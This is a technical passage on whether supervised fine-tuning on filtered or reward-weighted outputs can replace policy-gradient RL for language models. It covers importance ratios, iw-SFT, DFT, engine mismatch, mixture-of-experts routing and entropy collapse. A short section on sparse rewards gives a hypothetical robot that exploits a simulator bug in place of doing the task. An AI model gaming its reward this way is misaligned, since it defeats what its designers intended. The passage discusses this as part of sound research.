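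The identity stops holding when the data are stale. If an earlier policy $\mu$ generated the rollouts, the true policy gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\rho R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, where $\rho=\pi_\theta/\mu$ is the importance ratio for the whole response. SFT leaves out $\rho$, so it minimises the cross-entropy between the model and a fixed distribution, $\mu$ reweighted by reward, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains. With no negative examples the objective has an upper limit, which protects the model from the catastrophic failures that negative examples can cause. But training also keeps the model close to $\mu$, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new rollouts.

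### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, work out what SFT on stale, filtered data maximises. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the policy that generated the data. An importance ratio turns the expected reward into an average over that policy's responses:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\right]$$

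This requires $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to give some probability to every response that $\pi_\theta$ can produce. Every positive number $x$ satisfies $x\geq1+\log x$. Applying this to the ratio, with rewards that are never negative, gives

$$J(\theta)\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+C$$

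where $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. With 0/1 rewards, the remaining term is the average log-probability of the successful responses, multiplied by a constant. SFT on filtered data thus maximises a lower bound on the RL objective.

The curves $x$ and $1+\log x$ touch at $x=1$, where both have slope 1. When training starts from the reference policy, every ratio is 1, so the bound equals the expected reward and has the same gradient. This is the identity from before. As the model moves away from the reference policy, a gap opens between the bound and the expected reward. For a single response, the gap is 0.31 when the ratio is 2 and 6.7 when the ratio is 10. Long responses can reach such ratios after a modest change in the model.

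Qin and Springenberg show the effect with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives 1 half the time. A reference policy pulls each equally often and gets an average reward of 0.75. Among its successes, right pulls outnumber left pulls two to one, so a model that fits them perfectly pulls right two thirds of the time. Its average reward is 5/6, although always pulling right would give 1. The table shows the calculations for this case, with both gradients taken with respect to the log-odds of pulling right.

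| Probability of pulling right | Expected reward | SFT lower bound | Policy gradient | SFT gradient on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| 0.67 | 0.833 | 0.792 | +0.111 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.756 | +0.080 | −0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.113 | +0.005 | −0.243 |

The SFT and RL gradients are equal at the start. The SFT gradient reaches zero when the model's probability of pulling right is two thirds, and beyond that point it pushes the model away from the better policy. For a model that always pulls right, the bound is minus infinity, because the data contain successful left pulls and the model gives them zero probability.

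This relationship is older than language models and underlies reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal published in 2007 for controlling robots. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (Lin and Zhou, 2019) also builds an RL algorithm on a lower bound of this kind. Its agent explores, collects near-optimal attempts, and imitates them by maximising log-likelihood. Lin and Zhou argue that the supervised step has much lower variance than a policy gradient because its variance doesn't depend on the length of the task or the scale of the rewards. So one can accept that filtered imitation is reinforcement learning and still expect the supervised form to reduce variance.

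### Tightening the bound

Qin and Springenberg's remedy is importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT). They introduce a further distribution $q$ and apply the same inequality to $\pi_\theta/q$, which leads to the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\in D^+}\left[\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

with $D^+$ for the successful responses. Every choice of $q$ gives a valid lower bound, and the bound becomes exact when $q$ equals the current model. In practice they set $q$ to a slightly older copy of the model. On the lever problem this method learns to pull right every time.

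If $q$ is the current model, the gradient of this objective is the policy gradient with its importance ratio restored. Fixing SFT's shortfall therefore brings back the correction that reinforcement learning uses for stale data, along with its variance. Qin and Springenberg note that this variance grows as $q$ moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and that unrestricted importance weights could grow without limit or effectively discard much of the data. They clip and smooth the weights to prevent this, much as PPO and GRPO clip their ratios.

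A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with iw-SFT on 1,000 curated solutions scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data. iw-SFT also scored higher on graduate-level science questions (64.1% compared with 60.6%) and on an easier mathematics test (94.8% compared with 94.4%). AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain amounts to three problems, and the standard error of each score is about nine points.

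The experiment also differs from the theory because the reference policy's probabilities were unavailable. On the lever problem, the weights help because we know the reference policy pulled both levers equally often, so we can infer from the shortage of successful left pulls how often that lever failed. Qin and Springenberg report that Google's Gemini Flash wrote the 1,000 solutions. They had no access to its probabilities, so they used the starting Qwen model as a stand-in for the reference policy. The weights then measure how far training has already raised the probability of each solution, and they contain no information about failed attempts. iw-SFT may still be a useful way to emphasise some examples over others, but its gains on AIME are weak evidence for the bound.

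On simulated robot control, using a reference policy learned from the data, the gains were uneven. The weights raised the score on one walking task from 66.2 to 75.8 with data from a whole training run, but made almost no difference with data from expert policies.

### Reading supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

One can also run the comparison in the other direction and rewrite ordinary SFT as reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, take a prompt with one approved response $y^*$ and express the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own samples:

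$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The SFT gradient looks like a policy gradient whose reward is $1/\pi_\theta$ for the approved response and zero for every other response. One argument is that this inverse-probability weight makes SFT unstable, because it grows as the approved response becomes less likely. If this is right, supervised training lacks the stability that advocates of supervised reformulations hope to inherit.

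Their fix, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and holds this factor constant during differentiation. The gradient of the token's loss becomes $-\nabla\pi_\theta$ instead of $-\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so DFT maximises probabilities, whereas SFT maximises their logarithms.

The rewritten formula does not show that SFT is noisy, because SFT never samples from the model. It reads the approved response from the dataset every time, so for a given prompt there is no sampling noise, and the only randomness comes from which examples land in a batch. An algorithm that did sample from the model would have enormous variance. If a response had a probability of 0.001, the algorithm would find it about once in a thousand tries and multiply its gradient by 1,000.

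The individual gradients are also bounded with respect to the model's scores. For an approved token, SFT's derivative is −0.99 at a probability of 0.01 and −0.10 at 0.9. DFT multiplies these by the probability, giving −0.0099 and −0.09. Low-probability tokens therefore dominate SFT's gradient but contribute little to DFT's. If these tokens are mostly quirks of individual solutions, SFT's gradient could well vary more between batches than DFT's. Measuring the spread of gradients on a frozen model would settle this, but Wu and colleagues rely on accuracy curves and token probabilities.

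The experiments do show that SFT can generalise badly. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 15.9% on five benchmarks before training. After training on 100,000 worked mathematics problems, it averaged 18.0% with SFT and 31.6% with DFT. For a 7-billion-parameter version, SFT cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 6.7% to 2.5%. Data quality explains part of this. After three passes over solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, the smaller model reached 29.2% with SFT and 38.2% with DFT.

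DFT also has drawbacks that the theory does not predict. On factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%, presumably because a model gives low probability to facts it doesn't know. Also, under the derivation, the weights should apply to whole responses. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the average was 15.8%, no better than before training. Only the token-by-token version worked, so undoing the inverse-probability weight cannot be the full explanation.

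A simpler explanation for DFT's gain may be that it concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer tokens. Suppose the target next token is A in 60% of examples and B in 40%. SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. DFT's objective is linear in the probabilities, so its optimum gives A a probability of 1. Wu and colleagues found that DFT pushes token probabilities towards both extremes, and that RL methods do the same more mildly. They scored every model by random sampling at a temperature of 1, which favours models with more concentrated probabilities. Repeating the tests with the most likely token chosen at each step would show how much of the gain comes from this concentration.

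In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view of which method is stable, describing SFT as a stable but loose lower bound on the RL objective and DFT as a tighter bound that drifts. As DFT raises the probability of responses the model already favours, their weights grow and the rest of the data counts for less. In their medical experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DFT moved far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. With 10,000 training examples, it averaged 29.2% on three medical tests, below both SFT (33.4%) and the untrained model (31.4%). Adding a small KL penalty to DFT to keep the model near its starting point raised the average to 42.0%. SFT with the same penalty averaged only 31.0%.

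DFT trains on a fixed dataset, so the drift can't come from self-generated data. It probably arises because each response's weight depends on the model being trained. This narrows the sceptics' claim, because a supervised loss can create a feedback loop, as self-generated data can.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that the loss hardly matters. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 mathematics questions from the base model and kept about 140,000 correct ones. Training on these answers gave an average of 24.0% with the ordinary SFT loss and 35.4% with the DFT loss. The data, rewards and starting model were the same. GRPO reached 32.0% in their setup, but it used fresh rollouts and a learning rate 50 times lower, so that comparison is much less controlled.

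Jiang and colleagues conclude from formulas like those of Wu and colleagues that SFT and RL reduce to the same objective, so techniques for one may work for the other. That is a reasonable source of ideas, but unlike an ordinary RL reward, the "reward" $1/\pi_\theta$ changes with every model update. Wu and colleagues call the RL interpretation solely a theoretical lens.

### How much the reward leaves open

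Some people who work on AI safety think the label "reinforcement learning" is too broad to be useful here. An RL algorithm could have exactly the same gradients as supervised learning, for example by using each token's prediction loss as a negative reward. One could also train a second model to imitate one trained with RL. The second model would be formally supervised, but its behaviour would be no safer.

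On this view, stability depends mainly on how tightly the training signal constrains the solution. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches the top of a mountain 15 kilometres away. If training succeeds, the robot might walk there, or it might exploit an error in the physics simulation to launch itself across the landscape. Rewarding the placement of every step would make training easier and leave far fewer possible solutions. The result is hard to predict because the reward is sparse and distant. Such rewards also rarely work on their own, because an untrained robot almost never reaches the summit and so has nothing to learn from. Successful RL systems get their guidance from elsewhere, such as the rules of a game or, for language models, pretraining.

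Critics of this argument doubt that a system with enough structure to learn well will always be predictable to its designers. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns chess reliably, but nobody could predict its strategies from its code.

By this argument, filtered fine-tuning constrains a reasoning model little, even with a target at every token, because the model chose those tokens itself and the checking program only ruled out wrong final answers. Human-written solutions constrain the model more because a person chose each step. A fixed set of rollouts falls in between, leaving the model less room to explore than continual sampling does, since training can only reinforce what is already in the set.

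### Whether it counts as reinforcement learning

Researchers also disagree about whether repeatedly sampling outputs and training the model to imitate the highest-rated ones should be called RL. Those who call it RL point out that it steers the model towards high reward and closely resembles methods that the field already classes as RL. Others object that it doesn't assign credit over time, so the model learns to repeat successful attempts without learning which situations are valuable.

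For example, an agent might have gone from situation 2 to a high reward, from situation 1 directly to a medium reward, and from situation 1 through situation 2 to a low reward. Q-learning can combine these experiences to infer that the best route goes from 1 to 2 and then to the high reward, although the agent has never taken it. REINFORCE and imitation of top-rated attempts can't learn this route until the agent has taken it by chance. By this criterion, filtered fine-tuning belongs with REINFORCE, and so does GRPO, which also gives one score to a whole response.

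The exchange produced three questions that are more useful than the original one: whether the model learns from new data it generates, whether credit goes to individual situations, and whether training converges to the single best behaviour. Convergence depends on how attempts are rated. If every sufficiently good attempt passes, the model never learns to do better than a typical passing attempt. If better attempts are more likely to pass, repeated rounds eventually leave only the best. A program that checks final answers shows both patterns, because it rewards methods that succeed more often but gives the same rating to a clear proof and a clumsy one that reach the same answer.

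### From one step to many

Two methods with the same expected gradient are equivalent for a single step from the same parameters with fresh data. Filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE without a baseline stay identical over a whole run only if they also use the same batches, step sizes and optimisers. The equivalence does not extend to GRPO or PPO.

In the lever problem, all three methods start with the same gradient, 0.125, but soon diverge. SFT on the original data stops at an expected reward of 5/6. If developers instead alternate between refitting the model perfectly and sampling new data, each round doubles the odds of pulling right. The expected reward rises from 0.75 to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94 over the first three rounds, and reaches 0.9995 after ten. With the policy gradient, the expected reward also approaches 1, but more smoothly. Training on the fixed dataset is the most predictable but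 produces the worst final policy. Each new round of sampling allows further improvement but also restores the feedback loop.

But the feedback loop cannot explain every failure, since SuperHF also trained on fresh responses and avoided the explosions seen with PPO. Something specific to PPO or its settings must have contributed, so it may be possible to fix the policy-gradient method itself. Some losses that treat the reward as a class label also start with a policy-gradient step and diverge from it later, so a matching first gradient is weak evidence of how a run will end.

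## The case for making policy-gradient training stable instead

Researchers who favour fixing policy gradients attribute PPO's explosions to faults that engineers can find and fix, rather than to policy gradients in general. They point to differences between the token probabilities computed by the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them, rollouts from outdated versions of the model, changes in how mixture-of-experts models route tokens, and a loss of variety in the model's outputs. Their evidence comes mostly from training models on mathematics problems with GRPO and related methods.

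### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

The inference engine, the software that generates rollouts, is built for speed. It performs arithmetic in a different order from the training engine and rounds differently, so the two compute slightly different probabilities for each token.

These differences compound over a long response. If the training engine gives every token 1.001 times the probability that the inference engine gave it, the ratio for the whole response is about 2.72 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. This is the worst case, where every error is in the same direction. If each error were equally likely to be 0.1% too high or 0.1% too low, most would cancel, and a 10,000-token response would typically have a ratio within about 10% of 1.

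Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, measured the gap between training and inference probabilities on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that it widened with response length. They attribute the gap to BF16, the 16-bit number format most developers train in, which covers a wide range of values but has little precision. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, an older format with a narrower range but finer steps. Switching to FP16 made the gap in whole-response probabilities about 24 times smaller.

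To see whether this affected training, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that the model solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy on these problems in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Multiplying each token's gradient by the ratio between the engines' probabilities, with a cap on the ratio, raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but only delayed the collapse. A stricter correction, which uses the ratio for the whole response and discards responses whose ratio exceeds 3, kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy peaked at 95%. In FP16, a simple policy gradient with an importance ratio reached 99%, and the algorithms performed almost identically.

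FP16 also makes the training arithmetic more precise, so it might have helped for that reason rather than by reducing the mismatch. This is less likely because training also stopped collapsing when Qi and colleagues kept it in BF16 and raised only the inference engine's precision, to 32 bits. At least in this setup, the mismatch caused the collapse. Generation took nearly three times as long with 32-bit inference, but FP16 may be harder to use on extremely large models, whose values can exceed its range.

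A cap on the ratio also treats tokens unevenly. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the mismatch acts as a shift in a token's log-odds, which depends much less on the token's probability than the ratio does. A shift of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.10 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but only 1.001 for a token with a probability of 0.99. A cap loose enough for the unlikely token would miss a very large shift in the likely one. The paper therefore caps the shift instead. On three models, this gave the highest average score across five benchmarks of all the corrections tested.

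Gradient noise may contribute too. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) uses a better baseline to reduce the variance of the gradient, and reports that the gap between the engines then stayed small and training remained stable for longer. This is evidence that noise and collapse are related, although the dialogue experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues might suggest otherwise.

### Stale rollouts and the first-order approximation

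Stale rollouts cause a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues, in the Qwen team's *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split a token's importance ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the inference engine's probability at the time of sampling, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the training engine's probability with the same parameters, and the notation omits the preceding text. The first factor measures the mismatch between the engines, and the second measures staleness. *Jackpot* (2026) found that the two need separate corrections. Rejecting some sampled tokens to match the rollouts to the training engine prevented crashes from low-precision inference, but training on very stale rollouts still collapsed without a correct importance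 weight.

The split helps explain when token-by-token training is legitimate. Write each token's ratio as $1+\delta_t$. The exact correction for the whole response is then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\delta_t+\text{terms such as }\delta_i\delta_j$$

If every $\delta_t$ is small enough, the product terms hardly matter. The gradient of the whole-response ratio is then close to the sum of the gradients of the token ratios. Multiplying by the reward and averaging over rollouts gives the gradient of a token-level objective:

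$$J_{\text{token}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}R(x,y)\right]$$

Improving this objective therefore improves the expected reward, as long as the two policies stay close. How close they need to be depends on the response's length. For 1,000 tokens with the same $\delta$, the approximation compares with the exact ratio as follows.

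| $\delta$ for each token | Exact ratio | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.105 | 1.100 |
| 0.001 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | about 21,000 | 11 |

On this account, the correction for differences between the two engines is part of the objective, so leaving it out changes what the model is trained to do. Clipping helps because it limits staleness.

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory under deliberately harsh conditions, using 8-bit arithmetic for inference and BF16 for training. Their algorithm was REINFORCE with the group average as baseline, clipping, and token ratios capped at 5. Each update used 1,024 responses of up to 32,768 tokens. With one update per batch of rollouts, clipping has no effect, and the basic policy gradient with the importance ratio gave the most stable training and the best scores. The collapse without the ratio, described earlier, occurred in these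 experiments. They then took two, four or eight updates from each batch, so the later updates used staler responses. The results of those runs also depended on the model's architecture.

### Experts that change between sampling and training

Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A tiny numerical difference can change the router's choice and send the token through different parameters. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same team, reports that one gradient update changed roughly 10% of the experts selected for the same response. A token's importance ratio then compares probabilities from two partly different networks.

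Routing replay addresses this by recording the selected experts and reusing them when computing the gradient. One version, R2, reuses the experts the training engine selected before the updates, which reduces staleness. Another, R3, reuses the experts the inference engine selected while generating the response, which reduces both staleness and the mismatch between the two engines. Both versions introduce some bias, because the deployed model will select experts without replay.

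In the December experiments, runs with two or four updates per batch collapsed early if they lacked either clipping or routing replay. R2 worked better than R3 with two updates but worse with four and eight, and it could not keep training stable when the rollouts were very stale. Once Zheng and colleagues had stabilised training, runs with different numbers of updates reached similar peak performance. This is some of the best evidence for fixing policy gradients, since it suggests that instability, not the objective, had held these runs back.

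Routing replay does not replace the importance ratio. With one update per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve performance, and the run still failed quickly without the ratio. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), which introduced R3, had found that it stabilised training and called routing differences the primary source of instability in these models. Zheng and colleagues suggest the results differ because the earlier experiments ran for at most 180 steps and used more precise inference. *Relax* (2026) also found that R3 did not change the reward curve, although it cut the mismatch by about 38%. R3 slowed each training step by 32% in one system and 1.9% in another.

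The Qwen team's earlier solution was group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which needs no routing replay. It replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over the response:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

GSPO clips whole responses according to this average, so a few tokens routed to different experts barely affect it when a response has thousands of tokens. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues report that GSPO trained stably and learned more efficiently than GRPO with routing replay. They also found GRPO's collapses hard to reverse, even after returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the settings.

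However, $s(y)$ is not the true importance ratio. The paper's clipping limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004. A 10,000-token response at the upper limit is about 55 times as likely as when it was sampled, yet GSPO multiplies its gradient by only 1.0004. The weight therefore corrects almost nothing, and any benefit probably comes from the clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading. Removing the weight while keeping the clipping left the learning curves mostly unchanged on a mixture-of-experts model of the same size.

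### Why entropy collapses

Entropy can collapse even when the gradient is exact. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33. Raising the likely token to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the rare token to 0.2 increases the entropy to 0.50. Entropy therefore falls when high-probability tokens tend to have high advantages. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) summarises theoretical work that identifies this positive covariance between probability and advantage as the main driver of entropy collapse. The tokens to which a pretrained model gives high probability are often correct, so the covariance will often be positive.

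Clipping can make this worse. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a rare token that led to success can rise from a probability of 0.01 to only about 0.012 before clipping stops its gradient. A token at 0.9 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.08. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises the upper $\epsilon$ to 0.28 so that rare tokens can rise further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed each limit in turn and found that entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one. Two other remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict updates on the tokens with the strongest covariance.

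These remedies don't prevent every failure. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy on a mathematics test at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, and stayed near zero. Its responses had grown to the length limit, and the share containing a properly marked answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout was probably failing by then, so most groups had zero advantages and Clip-Cov had almost nothing to act on. Verma also reports a run in which Clip-Cov helped early on but response length later collapsed.

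Low entropy isn't always a sign of trouble. In the same comparison, another method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues for a more specific danger: updates on easier problems can make the model abandon a rare correct solution to a hard problem before it has been sampled often enough to be reinforced. For problems that the original model failed in all eight attempts, the paper replaces the GRPO loss with a KL penalty. Across three random seeds, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO.

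### Predictable scaling and practice in 2026

Fixing individual causes is more persuasive if the whole recipe then behaves predictably. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They modelled the pass rate on held-out problems as a function of the computing time $C$:

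$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computing time at which half the gain has arrived, and $B$ the steepness of the curve.

The starting recipe, which resembled GRPO, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Instability often coincided with truncation, in which responses are cut off at the length limit. At the usual batch size, training typically deteriorated once 10–15% of responses were truncated, and did not recover without intervention.

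The final recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing fixes. It computes the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, interrupts overlong reasoning to make the model answer, and trains on rollouts from a policy at most eight updates old. It also skips groups of rollouts that all receive the same reward and drops problems once the model solves them 90% of the time. Its loss, CISPO, caps each token's importance ratio but keeps the token's gradient, whereas GRPO's clipping can remove that gradient.

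ScaleRL ran for 100,000 GPU-hours without collapsing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Doubling the compute was a weaker test of the forecast than it sounds, because the fitted values of $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$ and $B=1.70$ imply that the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. Three repeated runs on a smaller budget had ceilings within 0.015 of each other, which is more direct evidence of predictability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so for coding and planning.

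It is harder to tell which fix was responsible. The 32-bit last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when added to an early recipe, but removing it from the complete recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. It is also unclear which loss is more stable. Khatri and colleagues preferred CISPO because several of their GSPO runs diverged, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not help on a larger mixture-of-experts model. The Qwen team reported stable training with GSPO and warned that CISPO can be unstable because it doesn't stop the gradients of tokens that have moved too far. The two teams used different models and software, so both may be right about their own systems.

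Practice in 2026 reflects this lack of agreement. Lambert, whose lecture covers open models up to April 2026, lists CISPO-style losses and the 32-bit last layer among the techniques that have lasted. He considers stability "much more tractable" than it used to be, though still an active research problem. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for every stage of training an agent, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses it for its stability on mixture-of-experts models. *P1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for physics olympiad problems, discards responses on which the two engines disagree too much.

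Published failure rates are harder to find than fixes. Lambert gives none, and Khatri and colleagues say only that GSPO diverged "on multiple occasions". Without failure counts like those from the SuperHF sweeps, it is hard to judge how reliable these fixes are outside the teams that developed them.

### What a supervised loss would change

CISPO brings the two approaches close together. Its loss for each token is

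$$-\min(\rho_t,c)\,A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

with the cap $c$ and the whole weight held constant during differentiation. This is cross-entropy multiplied by a number, just like reward-weighted SFT. The differences are that the number can be negative and includes an importance ratio.

A supervised loss without the ratio avoids part of the routing problem, because there is no ratio to distort when a token passes through different experts after an update. The inference engine may still choose different experts from the training engine, so the deployed model can differ from the trained one.

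The mismatch between engines is mostly hidden, and leaving the importance ratio out of the loss does not by itself prevent collapse. The Qwen run that left it out used the loss $-A\log\pi_\theta$, which looks like a weighted supervised loss, and it collapsed. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar failure on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. An objective with neither a ratio nor clipping collapsed within about 120–180 steps in both runs, although other researchers had trained successfully with such an objective. Adding a strong KL penalty stabilised it.

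Both of these failures involved negative weights, which filtered fine-tuning doesn't use. With only positive weights, the loss raises the training engine's probabilities for the responses the inference engine produced, so the mismatch should do less damage. A fair test would repeat the Qwen run without the ratio and set every negative advantage to zero.

Likelihood training tolerates old data better than policy-gradient training does, but the model will probably stop improving, as in the lever problem. Staleness is then easy to miss, because a plateau looks much healthier on a training curve than a crash.

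Supervised methods share the entropy problem when they train on fresh rollouts. Filtered fine-tuning then has the same expected update direction as REINFORCE, so it also reinforces successful tokens that are already likely. Zhou suggests that any method that strongly favours sampled successes could lose rare correct answers, though he did not test this on supervised methods.

Filtered fine-tuning and policy-gradient training can also both be left with nothing to learn from. In the Clip-Cov run that fell to 0.2%, filtered fine-tuning on fresh rollouts would have had almost no correct responses to train on. A developer who had saved successful responses from before step 3,600 could have trained on those instead, with either a supervised or a policy-gradient loss.

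## Training on filtered or reward-weighted outputs

Filtered fine-tuning usually runs in rounds, with each updated model generating the next batch of responses. Some developers weight the responses by reward instead of filtering them. Published versions differ mainly in how many gradient steps they take before sampling again, how much weight they give to hard problems, and whether they use failed responses.

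The weighted form goes back to reward-weighted regression in robotics. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares two later versions for language models. STaR (2022) generates one response per problem by choosing the most likely token at each step, and restarts every round from the original pretrained model. For difficult problems, it puts the answer in the prompt and has the model write reasoning that leads to that answer. RAFT (2023) samples several responses, keeps the highest-scoring ones and continues from the current model. ReST-EM treats the same cycle as expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is the reasoning behind a correct answer.

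### Many steps on a frozen batch

Policy-gradient theory treats stale rollouts as a source of error. Wang and colleagues show that under a reward-weighted SFT loss, they define a target of their own. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model that generated the batch and $Z(x)$ its average reward on prompt $x$. The reward-weighted rollout distribution is

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

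Substituting $Z(x)\,q$ for $\pi_{\text{old}}R$ in the expected update gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=Z(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-Z(x)\,\nabla\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The last step works because $q$ stays fixed while the model trains, so the only part of the KL divergence that changes is the cross-entropy. Every gradient step on the batch therefore moves the model towards the same distribution. These steps need no importance ratio because the aim is to match $q$ rather than follow the current model's policy gradient.

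Matching $q$ is worthwhile because its average reward is never less than the old model's. That average is $\mathbb{E}[R^2]/\mathbb{E}[R]$, with both expectations taken under the old model. With 0/1 rewards, $q$ is the old model restricted to its correct responses, so a model that matched it on every prompt would always answer correctly. Real models fall short because a batch contains only a few samples from $q$ for each prompt, and because all prompts share the same parameters.

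Wang and colleagues call their algorithm RE(S), where $S$ is the number of gradient steps per batch. They prove that it converges for every fixed $S$ and show that the gap to the best possible reward eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of gradient steps. The choice of $S$ affects only the length of an initial phase. In a simulation with 100 actions, the learning curves for different values of $S$ nearly coincided when the best action started with a probability of 0.9. When that probability started lower and the learning rate was higher, runs with larger $S$ fell behind at first and then caught up.

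Training on stale data can even be faster than training on fresh data, as the earlier comparison of 460 steps with 10,000 suggested. To see why, suppose a model has three methods for solving a problem, which succeed 100%, 70% and 30% of the time, and it uses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. Its average reward is 0.503. REINFORCE on fresh rollouts changes each method's score by the method's probability multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average reward. The changes are +0.005 for the best method, +0.097 for the second-best and −0.102 for the worst. The second-best method gains nearly twenty times as much as the best one because the model tries it so much more often. Soon the model uses it almost every time, and the best method is too rare to affect the gradient much.

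If the model instead fits each frozen batch exactly, each round multiplies every method's probability by its success rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of the best method against the second-best rise by a factor of 1.43 per round, however rare the best method is. The best method becomes the most common after 11 rounds and reaches 96% after 20. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Fresh sampling quickly reached the level of the second-best action and stayed there for a long time, while training with $S=512$ improved steadily.

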